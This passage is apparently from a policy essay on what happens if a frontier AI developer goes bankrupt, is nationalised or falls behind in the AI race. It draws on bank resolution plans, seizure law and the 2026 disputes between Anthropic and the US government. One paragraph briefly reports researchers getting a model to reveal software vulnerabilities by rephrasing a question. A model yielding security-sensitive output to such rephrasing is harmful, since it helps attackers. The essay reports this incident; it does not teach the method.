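Bankruptcy would stop much of this chain reaction inside the company. Under US law, creditors must stop collecting debts once a company files, and suppliers generally can't cancel a contract just because of the filing. The company can also abandon contracts it no longer wants, leaving the suppliers to claim damages alongside other unsecured creditors. The suppliers would then lose most of the $900 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed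 $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and that the owners of those datacentres can borrow to build them because Anthropic has promised to pay. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes cloud companies lending to AI developers against their chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia backing debt for OpenAI's datacentres. If a developer failed, a supplier that had lent to it would lose both its customer and its loan.

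### The backstop episode

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps governments would help pay for its datacentres. Asked what the government might do, she mentioned "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let OpenAI borrow more against its chips.

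Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop, and that the word had "muddied the point" she was making about government and industry each doing their part. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He added that the country had at least five major developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He also doubted that anyone had actually asked for a bailout. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its datacentres, that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that OpenAI should fail if it got it wrong and couldn't recover.

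OpenAI had asked for a different kind of public money. In a letter to the White House dated 27 October, it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI datacentres and servers, and suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for makers of electrical grid equipment. Altman acknowledged that the company had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. None of this would have covered OpenAI's own debts, so the letter does not contradict Altman's denial.

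Friar's guarantee was closer to a bailout than OpenAI's correction suggested, although, unlike in a usual bailout, lenders would have received it before anything went wrong. If a guarantee cut the interest on $100 billion of loans from 8 to 5 per cent, the borrower would save $3 billion a year. Lenders would accept the lower rate only because taxpayers would repay them if the borrower failed.

After those two days, neither OpenAI nor the government could easily discuss what would happen if the company failed. If OpenAI published a plan involving the government, lenders and reporters would take it as evidence that the company still expected help. A plan from officials would weaken their refusal and, through moral hazard, might encourage the borrowing they had refused to insure. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) was written by people with no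 lenders to reassure, and it openly discusses a rescue in the form of a state takeover.

Without promising anybody money, officials could have tested Sacks's claim that other companies would take over. The claim is plausible if one developer fails because of its own mistakes, since the datacentres would still exist and their owners would be eager to rent them to a rival. It is much less plausible if demand for AI falls generally or lenders lose confidence in the whole industry, because the rivals buy from the same suppliers and would be short of money too. Even in the first case, a hospital or government office might need weeks to move its work to another company's model and check that the new model behaved properly.

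### What a failure plan would have to settle

A plan for the failure of an AI company would have to cover who takes custody of its models. In a bankruptcy, their weights are property that the company can sell to repay creditors. The US government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but it can't use that power to block an American buyer with poor security. Creditors want the highest price, so they would probably oppose deleting a dangerous model or accepting a lower bid from a safer owner. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise is useful for researchers, but it would lapse when the company ceased to exist and somebody else had to decide what to do with the weights.

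Users' data raises a similar conflict. People tell chatbots about their health and marriages, and companies upload contracts and source code. A buyer might pay more for these records than for the software. The plan could require the company to delete conversations before a sale, or to let users move them elsewhere first. Either requirement would have to be written so that a court would still enforce it once creditors were owed money.

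Keeping a bankrupt developer's service running would be easier than its commitments suggest. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research. At that rate, ninety days of service would cost about $1.2 billion, or 1 per cent of the cash it held before going public. OpenAI also earned more from its customers in early 2026 than it spent on serving them. A bankrupt developer that stopped training new models could therefore pay for its existing service out of revenue for a while, if customers stayed. They might not stay long, because a model that nobody is improving falls behind its rivals within months.

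A failing AI company needs to keep its security team even if it loses its customers, because its model weights will be just as easy to steal after it stops paying salaries, and perhaps easier. Staff whose shares have become worthless have a strong incentive to take other jobs. Keeping 200 security engineers for ninety days at $1 million a year each would cost about $50 million. That is very little compared with the value of the models, but someone has to set the money aside before the company needs it.

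Safety commitments are the hardest thing to preserve when an AI company fails. A buyer of a developer's model weights doesn't automatically inherit its promises to test the models or limit their use. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models, so a company that only bought one might not be covered. Anthropic's oversight would probably not survive a sale of its models either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of financially disinterested people can elect most of the company's directors. That power is attached to shares in Anthropic, so it wouldn't apply to a buyer who took only the models.

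### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose chatbots act as companions and fictional characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, and it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it, Futurism reported. It planned to sell its business to repay creditors, and it could sell users' chats as part of this.

Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale of the chats, according to TechSpot. US bankruptcy law gave them some support. When a company's privacy policy forbids selling personal information, the court normally has to bring in an independent ombudsman before approving a sale that would break the policy. The judge may still approve the sale after hearing the ombudsman's advice. In a similar dispute in 2025, states objected to the sale of DNA data from customers of the genetic testing company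 23andMe.

In early December a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The court had yet to approve the bid. Character.AI said the service would keep running and users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. So an ordinary bankruptcy seems able to keep a small chatbot service running and find it an owner in about two months. But the argument over the chats came after the company had failed, when the creditors' money depended on the outcome. With a public plan, users could have known what would happen to their conversations before they wrote them.

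The case is a poor guide to the other problems. Few people would worry about who owned a companion chatbot's weights, but a model that can break into computer networks would be dangerous if its owner were careless. A court can also sell a $32 million business without disrupting anyone's supply of chips or loans.

### How banks plan their own failure

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, nobody had a workable plan for dismantling it, and the confusion made a financial crisis much worse. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires large banking groups to write resolution plans, often called living wills. Each group must explain to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) how it could be wound up quickly and in an orderly way under ordinary bankruptcy law. The rule at first covered groups with at least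 $50 billion in assets, but in 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let regulators include some smaller groups.

Regulators require a group to plan for failure without a government rescue. The plan has to identify the services the economy can't do without, and show where each subsidiary would find cash and who would run its computers. The public part describes the business and outlines the strategy. The confidential part contains details that competitors or nervous lenders could misuse, such as forecast losses and weaknesses in particular subsidiaries.

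In April 2016 the two regulators jointly rejected the plans of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. They published their letters to the banks with some passages removed. JPMorgan, for example, had not shown that it could get enough cash to each subsidiary in a crisis. Four of the banks corrected their plans in time, but Wells Fargo did not. In December the regulators barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the penalty the following April.

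No bank suffered a run because regulators publicly criticised its plan for failure. This is good evidence that such criticism can be made without causing a company to fail, although markets were calm and depositors had insurance. The planning also changed how banks do business. Many moved shared computer systems into separate subsidiaries that could keep working if the rest of the group failed. From 2014 the biggest banks agreed to delay using some cross-default clauses in their financial contracts, and US regulators later made such terms compulsory. An AI developer would need similar commitments from its suppliers.

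Silicon Valley Bank, the first large US bank to fail after the rejections, had hardly any resolution plan to use. Its parent had about $210 billion in assets, below the new threshold for a Dodd-Frank plan. The bank itself had filed its first plan under a separate FDIC rule in December 2022. Three months later customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and asked for about $100 billion more the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Over the weekend the government decided to protect all deposits, including those above the insurance limit. A buyer took over most of the business two weeks later. Shareholders lost their money, but the government still improvised a rescue of depositors that a good plan should have made unnecessary.

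Credit Suisse had a much better plan, but the Swiss authorities chose not to use it. In March 2023 they could have turned tens of billions of francs of the bank's bonds into shares, so that its investors paid for its repair. Instead they arranged a takeover by UBS, with public guarantees and emergency legislation. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that the plan had been an "executable alternative" to the takeover. Nobody can settle the disagreement because the plan was never tried, but it did give the authorities an alternative to compare with the UBS deal.

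### What would carry over to AI companies

The ban on assuming a rescue would help most with the problem Friar ran into. If every leading developer had to file a plan that assumed no rescue, none would seem to be asking for public money, and officials could read the plans without weakening their refusal to provide it. Dividing the plans into public and confidential parts would also suit AI companies, because customers could learn how long the service would continue and what would happen to their data, while only the regulator saw the targets and default clauses that Anthropic has blacked out.

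Congress would have to pass a new law to require AI developers to plan for their own failure, because Dodd-Frank covers only financial companies. It would also have to decide who would handle a failed developer, as the FDIC does for banks. The FDIC can take control of a bank on a Friday and reopen it on Monday, has an insurance fund, and has handled hundreds of failures. An AI developer would go before a bankruptcy judge who may never have dealt with model weights, and no fund exists to pay for its electricity. Anthropic has no depositors who can withdraw $42 billion in a day, so it would probably have months of warning, and a plan could require it to start preparing when its cash fell below an agreed level.

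When a bank fails, regulators mostly want its essential services to continue, but an AI regulator might sometimes want a failed developer's service to stop. If no bidder for a model could protect it from theft, the safest course might be to switch it off and lock away or delete the weights, however much creditors lost. Plans designed for failing banks don't cover that decision. Finding a suitable buyer would also be difficult, because the companies best able to run a failed developer's models are its rivals and its cloud suppliers, several of which already own shares in it or have lent it money.

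The choice of scenario would matter as much as it did in the European stress tests. If the scenario were that Larkfield ran out of money while everyone else was doing well, it could write a convincing plan in which a healthy competitor bought its models and hired its staff. A regulator would learn more by asking Larkfield what it would do if its largest supplier and its likeliest buyer got into trouble in the same month.

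## Nationalisation of an AI company

A state could buy a failed AI developer or take over a healthy one. When TIME magazine asked President Trump on 28 September 2026 whether he would nationalise the leading AI labs, he said no. When the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he replied, "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

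American politicians and commentators discuss nationalisation quite openly. It is much harder to find anything from the US executive branch or a leading developer explaining what would justify a takeover, who would run the company immediately afterwards, and how much the owners would be paid. Yet during 2026 the government used or threatened several kinds of control over Anthropic that stopped short of ownership.

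### Degrees of state control

| Step | What the government can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract pressure | Demand certain terms as the price of its custom | Refuse, and lose the custom |
| Procurement ban | Stop its agencies and their contractors using the model in government work | Sell to everyone else |
| Export control | Decide which foreigners may use the model | Sell to Americans, if it can tell who they are |
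| Defense Production Act | Make the company supply the government first | Run the rest of its business |
| Equity stake | Share in the profits and vote | Outvote the government, if the stake is small |
| Seizure | Appoint the managers and direct the company | Go to court over the seizure or the price |

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them before anyone else's. How far it reaches with AI is uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that this depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities cut both ways. An order for the Claude that Anthropic already sells, ahead of other customers, would resemble an ordinary order for steel. An order to train a new version without the usual restrictions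 would be harder to justify, because Anthropic doesn't make that product. (Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its fight with the Pentagon.)

In June 2026, Trump raised the idea of the government taking stakes in AI companies. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) linked OpenAI to a plan to donate shares to a public wealth fund, and reported that Anthropic had stayed out. In July, OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Anthropic and the White House had held no such talks, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

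Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) calls such stakes nationalisation, a loose use of the word because the other owners can outvote a 5 per cent holder. A small stake would still give the government a financial reason to favour OpenAI when it regulated OpenAI's rivals. Some shares also carry power far out of proportion to their price. In 2025 the government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which brings in no profits but lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants.

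### Anthropic and the US government in 2026

Anthropic's contracts with the Department of Defense barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept that wording within three days. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials said that if Anthropic refused, the department might declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to take the software anyway. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a department that thinks a product endangers its systems has little reason to force the maker to supply it.

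Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, Hegseth's department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic sued, and later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the designation challenged in her court and the wider federal ban while the case continued (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*).

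On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, called export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody, presumably because it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government had not published the order, so the public first learned of it from Anthropic.

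The order seems to have started with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the result to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal in any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained, "There's nothing open and public about how we are determining this." He was right that outsiders couldn't check the government's reasoning, though officials may have had evidence they didn't want attackers to read.

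The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, after first letting a few American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security problems and deal with them, among other things, according to the broadcaster DW. Anthropic has since told investors that the controls might return (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

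The courts then reached opposite results on the supply-chain designation. On 27 August Lin permanently blocked it, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. Her ruling still let the Pentagon choose another supplier by lawful means (MeriTalk). She thought the government's dealings with Anthropic were inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its own software.

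On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) starts from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The company and the department had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority thought the department could reasonably conclude that Claude might not work when needed. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, because it thought the department had acted over a refused contract term, not the company's support for regulation.

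Both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes, but the judges disagree about why the government acted. The law before the appeals court defines the risk partly as sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. That wording doesn't easily describe a supplier that openly lists what its product won't do, though the definition also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny its use. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major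 cases since 2018.

### Control without ownership

Nationalisation includes effective control, so some of these steps might qualify even though the government never owned a share. A reasonable test is whether the government could still decide who used a model, or how they used it, if Anthropic gave up all its government business.

The Pentagon's ultimatum fails this test because Anthropic could refuse it and did. The supply-chain designation mostly fails it too. The designation hurt Anthropic because it applied to the Pentagon's contractors as well as the Pentagon itself, but it gave officials no say over what Claude did for a bank or a hospital. The Pentagon also acted as a dissatisfied customer would, saying by June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

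The export order comes much closer to nationalisation. For about three weeks the government decided who could use two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic could not have escaped the order by giving up its government contracts. But officials could only block access, not make Anthropic train a model or serve a particular customer. Anthropic also kept its other models, its staff and the weights, and it chose to cut off American users whom the order did not mention.

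But if a government can block a company's products, it can use that power to give the company instructions. Anthropic promised changes to its security work, and the government let it sell its products again. If officials repeated this with every important release, they could influence much of how the company built its models without buying shares or passing a law. David Linthicum, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected the two sides to resolve the dispute quickly and then repeat it six weeks later. He also thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, in which case the government would be influencing a company it hadn't sent a letter to.

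The Defense Production Act would have let the government make Anthropic supply something, which the export order could not do. Hegseth threatened to use the act but chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no court has had to decide whether the government can use the act to change what a model refuses to do.

### The law on seizing a company

The Takings Clause in the Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts interpret public use broadly, so the clause would affect how much the government pays for an AI company more than whether it can take the company. Compensation is usually the market value, and judges base it on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain.

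The president also needs legal authority to take the property, which usually must come from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do this, because no statute allowed it and Congress had earlier rejected giving presidents such a power. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when acting with Congress's approval and weakest when acting against its wishes.

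The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition some kinds of property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A president who wanted to seize an AI company today would therefore need a new law, a creative reading of an old one, or an emergency so severe that judges were unwilling to intervene. Youngstown, the 1952 Supreme Court ruling against Truman's seizure of steel mills, makes a sudden seizure risky for a president, but it offers less protection if Congress is frightened too.

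### Seizing two shares

In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) first imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Seizing all of them would cost the government $200 million. The government could instead seize 51 per cent for $102 million and, as majority shareholder, still replace the board and executives.

The second method, buying a majority of the ordinary shares, would not give the government control of Anthropic. A company owned by the founders holds a single "Class F" share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a "Class T" share that appoints most of the directors. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking, 51 per cent of the ordinary shares would cost about $714 billion and still leave the government with a minority of the votes.

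The two control shares have no claim on Anthropic's profits, however, so Porcaro suggests seizing only those shares. The government would then control the company, while others would still own nearly all of its economic value. He thinks the government would owe some compensation, since control of Anthropic is worth something, but perhaps far less than $1.4 trillion. The government would probably want both shares. Mowshowitz notes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. If that rule survived a seizure, the founders' resignations might deprive the government of most of what it had gained from the Class F share.

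Porcaro concedes that even in the simple example, shareholders could argue that a buyer of the whole company should pay more than the market price, or that the president needed approval from Congress. Minority shareholders could claim that the government had in effect taken their shares too. This would be easier to argue if the government closed the company than if it ran the business much as before. In Anthropic's case, he adds, seizing two control shares would be novel, a court might be sceptical, and engineers could leave.

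He expects the ordinary shareholders to have a surprisingly weak claim, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has warned them that the trust may act against their financial interests. That may be too pessimistic. Investors accepted that the trustees might put safety before profit, which is different from accepting that a government might replace the trustees and give the models to the army for free. If the share price fell by half after such a seizure, judges would have an obvious measure of the owners' loss, and the discount could disappear. Still, the example shows that founders who arrange their company so that nobody can buy control also concentrate it in one place, where the government might seize it. OpenAI has a similar problem, because a nonprofit with 26 per cent of its shares appoints the whole board.

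Porcaro writes that Anthropic's S-1 may leave out the risk of a government seizure. Nolan's article in Fortune, published two weeks earlier, has a heading that lists "possible nationalization" among the filing's political risks. The two accounts may be compatible, because a filing could list nationalisation as a political risk without explaining that the government might take control cheaply, which is Porcaro's main concern. Either way, a risk statement of this kind would not tell shareholders what they would be paid.

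### Who has discussed nationalisation openly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence, because he thought no start-up could keep such a technology secure or be trusted to command it. He thought the labs might join more or less voluntarily and work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without the government having to buy them. At the end of 2026 the government has no publicly known project of this kind, though it has intervened about as forcefully as he expected.

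Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that the US government was more likely to gain influence through many smaller measures, which it called "soft nationalization", than by taking ownership. The events of 2026 fit that forecast fairly well. Also in 2024, Forethought, another research group, considered whether Western countries should merge their most advanced AI work into a single project. It tentatively concluded that they shouldn't, largely because of the power this would give to whoever ran the project.

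The most direct attempt to make officials plan for nationalisation is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing advanced models without taking part. The programme would also have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill doesn't call for nationalisation, but it would require the department to work out what nationalisation would involve, so officials could do that work without seeming to want the result.

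By 2026 nationalisation had become an ordinary political debate. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further than OpenAI's proposed donation of shares, according to Tech Times. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that people have called for central control of every major technology, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. These writers can speak openly at little risk because they have no shares to sell and no court case to defend.

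### Why companies and the executive publish no terms

An AI company that published a plan for its own nationalisation would probably unsettle its investors. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is worth $1 trillion, and its investors think they would lose 40 per cent of their money in a seizure. If the plan raised their estimate of the chance of seizure from 2 to 7 per cent, Larkfield would lose about 2 per cent of its value, or $20 billion. Foreign customers might also look for a supplier that the US government could not take over.

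A plan for an orderly handover would also weaken Larkfield's position with the government. Larkfield is partly protected from seizure by the likelihood that its engineers would leave, since the company would be worth much less without them. The plan would show officials that they could keep the company working. If it also named an acceptable price, government lawyers would quote it in court as the most that the owners could expect.

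The executive has different reasons for avoiding public analysis of nationalisation. Embarrassment is probably not the main one, because Trump readily discusses government shareholdings. Officials may prefer a vague threat because a company can't easily disprove it or prepare for it. Publishing exact conditions for a takeover would also give developers a reason to stay just short of them. For example, if a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities would trigger a takeover, a developer would have an incentive not to run the test.

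Announcing any compensation terms would cause problems. If the government promised to pay the full market price, investors would have a buyer of last resort, which would create the same moral hazard as a promised bailout. If it said it would pay only for the control shares, investors in every founder-controlled AI company would want a higher return. One extra percentage point on $500 billion of new funding would cost the industry $5 billion a year, while the administration is trying to help it grow. A written plan could also be used as evidence in court. Judge Lin ruled against the government partly because of evidence about its motives, and a memo on how to take over an uncooperative developer would be important evidence in the next case.

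These are good reasons for keeping the trigger and the price confidential, but they apply much less to what would happen afterwards. Officials could publish rules on who may hold the weights, how long existing customers would keep their service, and whether the developer's safety commitments would continue, without revealing when they might act or what they would pay. The rules might even reassure investors, who now have to guess. Larkfield would find it harder to publish first, because any such document would make people wonder whether it had heard of plans to nationalise it.

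Staffing would be the hardest detail for officials to improvise. In 1952 Sawyer told the presidents of the steel companies to keep running their mills on the government's behalf. This was workable because, even if they resented the seizure, they did not object to making steel. The people who run an AI company might well object to what the government wanted its models to do, and an order like the one in June would shut out all the foreign researchers among them.

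## Losing the AI race

American executives, officials and commentators talk more freely about losing the AI race than about the other three outcomes, but they mostly use it as a warning. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran an advertisement addressed to the new president that read "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites the advertisement alongside an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

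People use the threat of losing to support contradictory policies. Andreessen wanted less regulation. Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has blamed such controls for helping China. A commentary in Daily Caller (2025) calls a world run on Chinese AI "a disastrous scenario" and concludes that America should compete on size instead of innovation. Any of them may be right about the policy, but they can all make their argument without working out how the country would cope with losing, and working that out might make the threat less frightening.

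These warnings have a mixed record. Ignatius writes in *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?* that a group chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, concluded in 2022 that the United States was unlikely to close its growing technology gaps with China without targeted action. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and American companies have led in that kind of AI ever since.

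### What would count as defeat

Whether a company or country can close a rival's lead depends partly on how fast each side is improving. Suppose Larkfield, a fictional developer, is six months behind a competitor. If both improve at the same speed, Larkfield will still be six months behind in a year, and one good idea might close the gap. But if the competitor's own models let it do two months' research every month, Larkfield will be 18 months behind by then, measured at its own pace. Copying can help a follower catch up, because it can hire the leader's staff or train its models on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation.

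A company can fall behind in the AI race even if its country stays ahead. If OpenAI left Anthropic far behind, Anthropic's shareholders would suffer but the American lead would be intact. When an executive warns about China, it may be unclear whether they are worried about a defeat for the country or for their company.

For a country, defeat is harder to define. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary who co-chaired Schmidt's group, made one of the few attempts. Mongilio reports his view that a victorious China could use AI and biotechnology to strengthen its economy, military and society at other countries' expense. This describes the harm, but wouldn't help an official decide whether their country had already lost. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including races to innovate,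 to use AI in the economy and in national security, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world buys. A country could have the best models and still lose if its army and factories were slow to use them.

### Strategies for winning

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is headed "Winning the Race". In it, three senior officials call the race "America's to win" and the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". They never define losing or explain what the government would do afterwards. They come closest when they warn that if America fails to meet foreign demand for AI, other countries will turn to its rivals.

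The officials told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how well American, rival and enemy security services were adopting AI. They also wanted the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to assess the state of international competition. The government would therefore probably know if the country was falling behind. The plan calls for "prudent planning" in case AI systems fail, but it doesn't cover what to do if the United States loses the race. Officials may have covered that in a classified document, where it would fit more naturally than in a public one.

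Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. That picture also discourages planning, because it implies that nothing remains to be done after the finish. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also rejects the picture and describes a continuing contest over the quality of models, their use at home, their sale abroad and each country's political stability.

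Anthropic's paper presents two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and army and sells them cheaply around the world. The introduction mentions that China might overtake America, but the detailed scenario stops at "neck-and-neck". Since Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026, its bad scenario differs little from the present, at least in model quality. Its three recommendations, which are to close loopholes in the export controls, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad, all aim to avoid that scenario. None covers what democracies should do if these measures fail.

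A month before the White House published its plan, Foreign Affairs (2025) carried an essay urging Washington to prepare for finishing second, with a final section called "Losing the right way". Its proposals are practical:

- Persuade standards bodies to agree on common ways of connecting software to AI models, so that users can switch between American and Chinese ones.
- Put a layer of software between each application and the model beneath it, so that a company can replace the model without rebuilding everything.
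- For sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, check the answers of a powerful foreign model against those of a weaker model that Americans trust.
- Let hospitals and companies share some data with Chinese developers, after removing or disguising personal details, if the benefits outweigh the risk.

This is close to a national response plan, though nobody has the job of carrying it out. Its weakest assumption is that the winner would keep selling access to its models. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models with a single letter, and a victorious China could do the same. A model that a hospital has already downloaded is safer from this, but Anthropic reports that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private. The checking system also becomes less useful as the gap between models widens, because a weak model may be unable to verify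 a much stronger one's answers.

### A leaked memo and a softened remark

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document arguing that the company was losing its edge, according to Fortune (2023). Somebody posted it on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. "We aren't positioned to win this arms race," Sernau wrote, "and neither is OpenAI."

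He thought the winners would be the amateurs and academics who were improving LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked that March. With $100 and a model of 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), they were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. They used a cheap method that adjusts a model by adding a small set of numbers, so one person's improvement could be added to another's. Google lost such improvements every time it trained a giant model from scratch.

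As a fallback, Sernau also proposed that Google stop expecting to catch up, publish the weights of some small models, and profit from other people's work on them, as it had with Android and Chrome.

His main prediction was wrong. He expected nobody to pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, but free models have stayed some months behind the best. Anthropic, which doesn't release its models' weights, had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google is still one of the leading developers. It began releasing small open models in 2024, much as he had advised, though nobody has shown that his memo was the reason.

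No one has shown that the leak did Google lasting harm. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions. That answer was enough because the memo was one engineer's opinion. A board paper reaching the same conclusions would have been much harder to dismiss.

As head of a company, Huang had less freedom. On 5 November 2025, the same day OpenAI's Sarah Friar mentioned a government backstop, he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) links the remark to his frustration at the number of new AI rules American states were considering. He also blamed Western cynicism and export restrictions, and said companies could get energy more easily in China.

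Within hours, Nvidia released a statement in which Huang called China "nanoseconds behind America" (Quartz, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks after saying 'China is going to win'*). Nolan (2025) points out that he may have had a vested interest, and Nvidia stood to gain from looser controls on its sales to China. The softer statement served that interest equally well, because a narrow lead is also a reason to change policy. Huang had turned his forecast of defeat back into a warning, and the discussion did not cover what America would do if China won.

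### Developers that fear falling behind

Anthropic's S-1 lists losing the AI race as a risk. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning that its models do much of the work of building better models. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that strict regulation in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere develop and expand faster.

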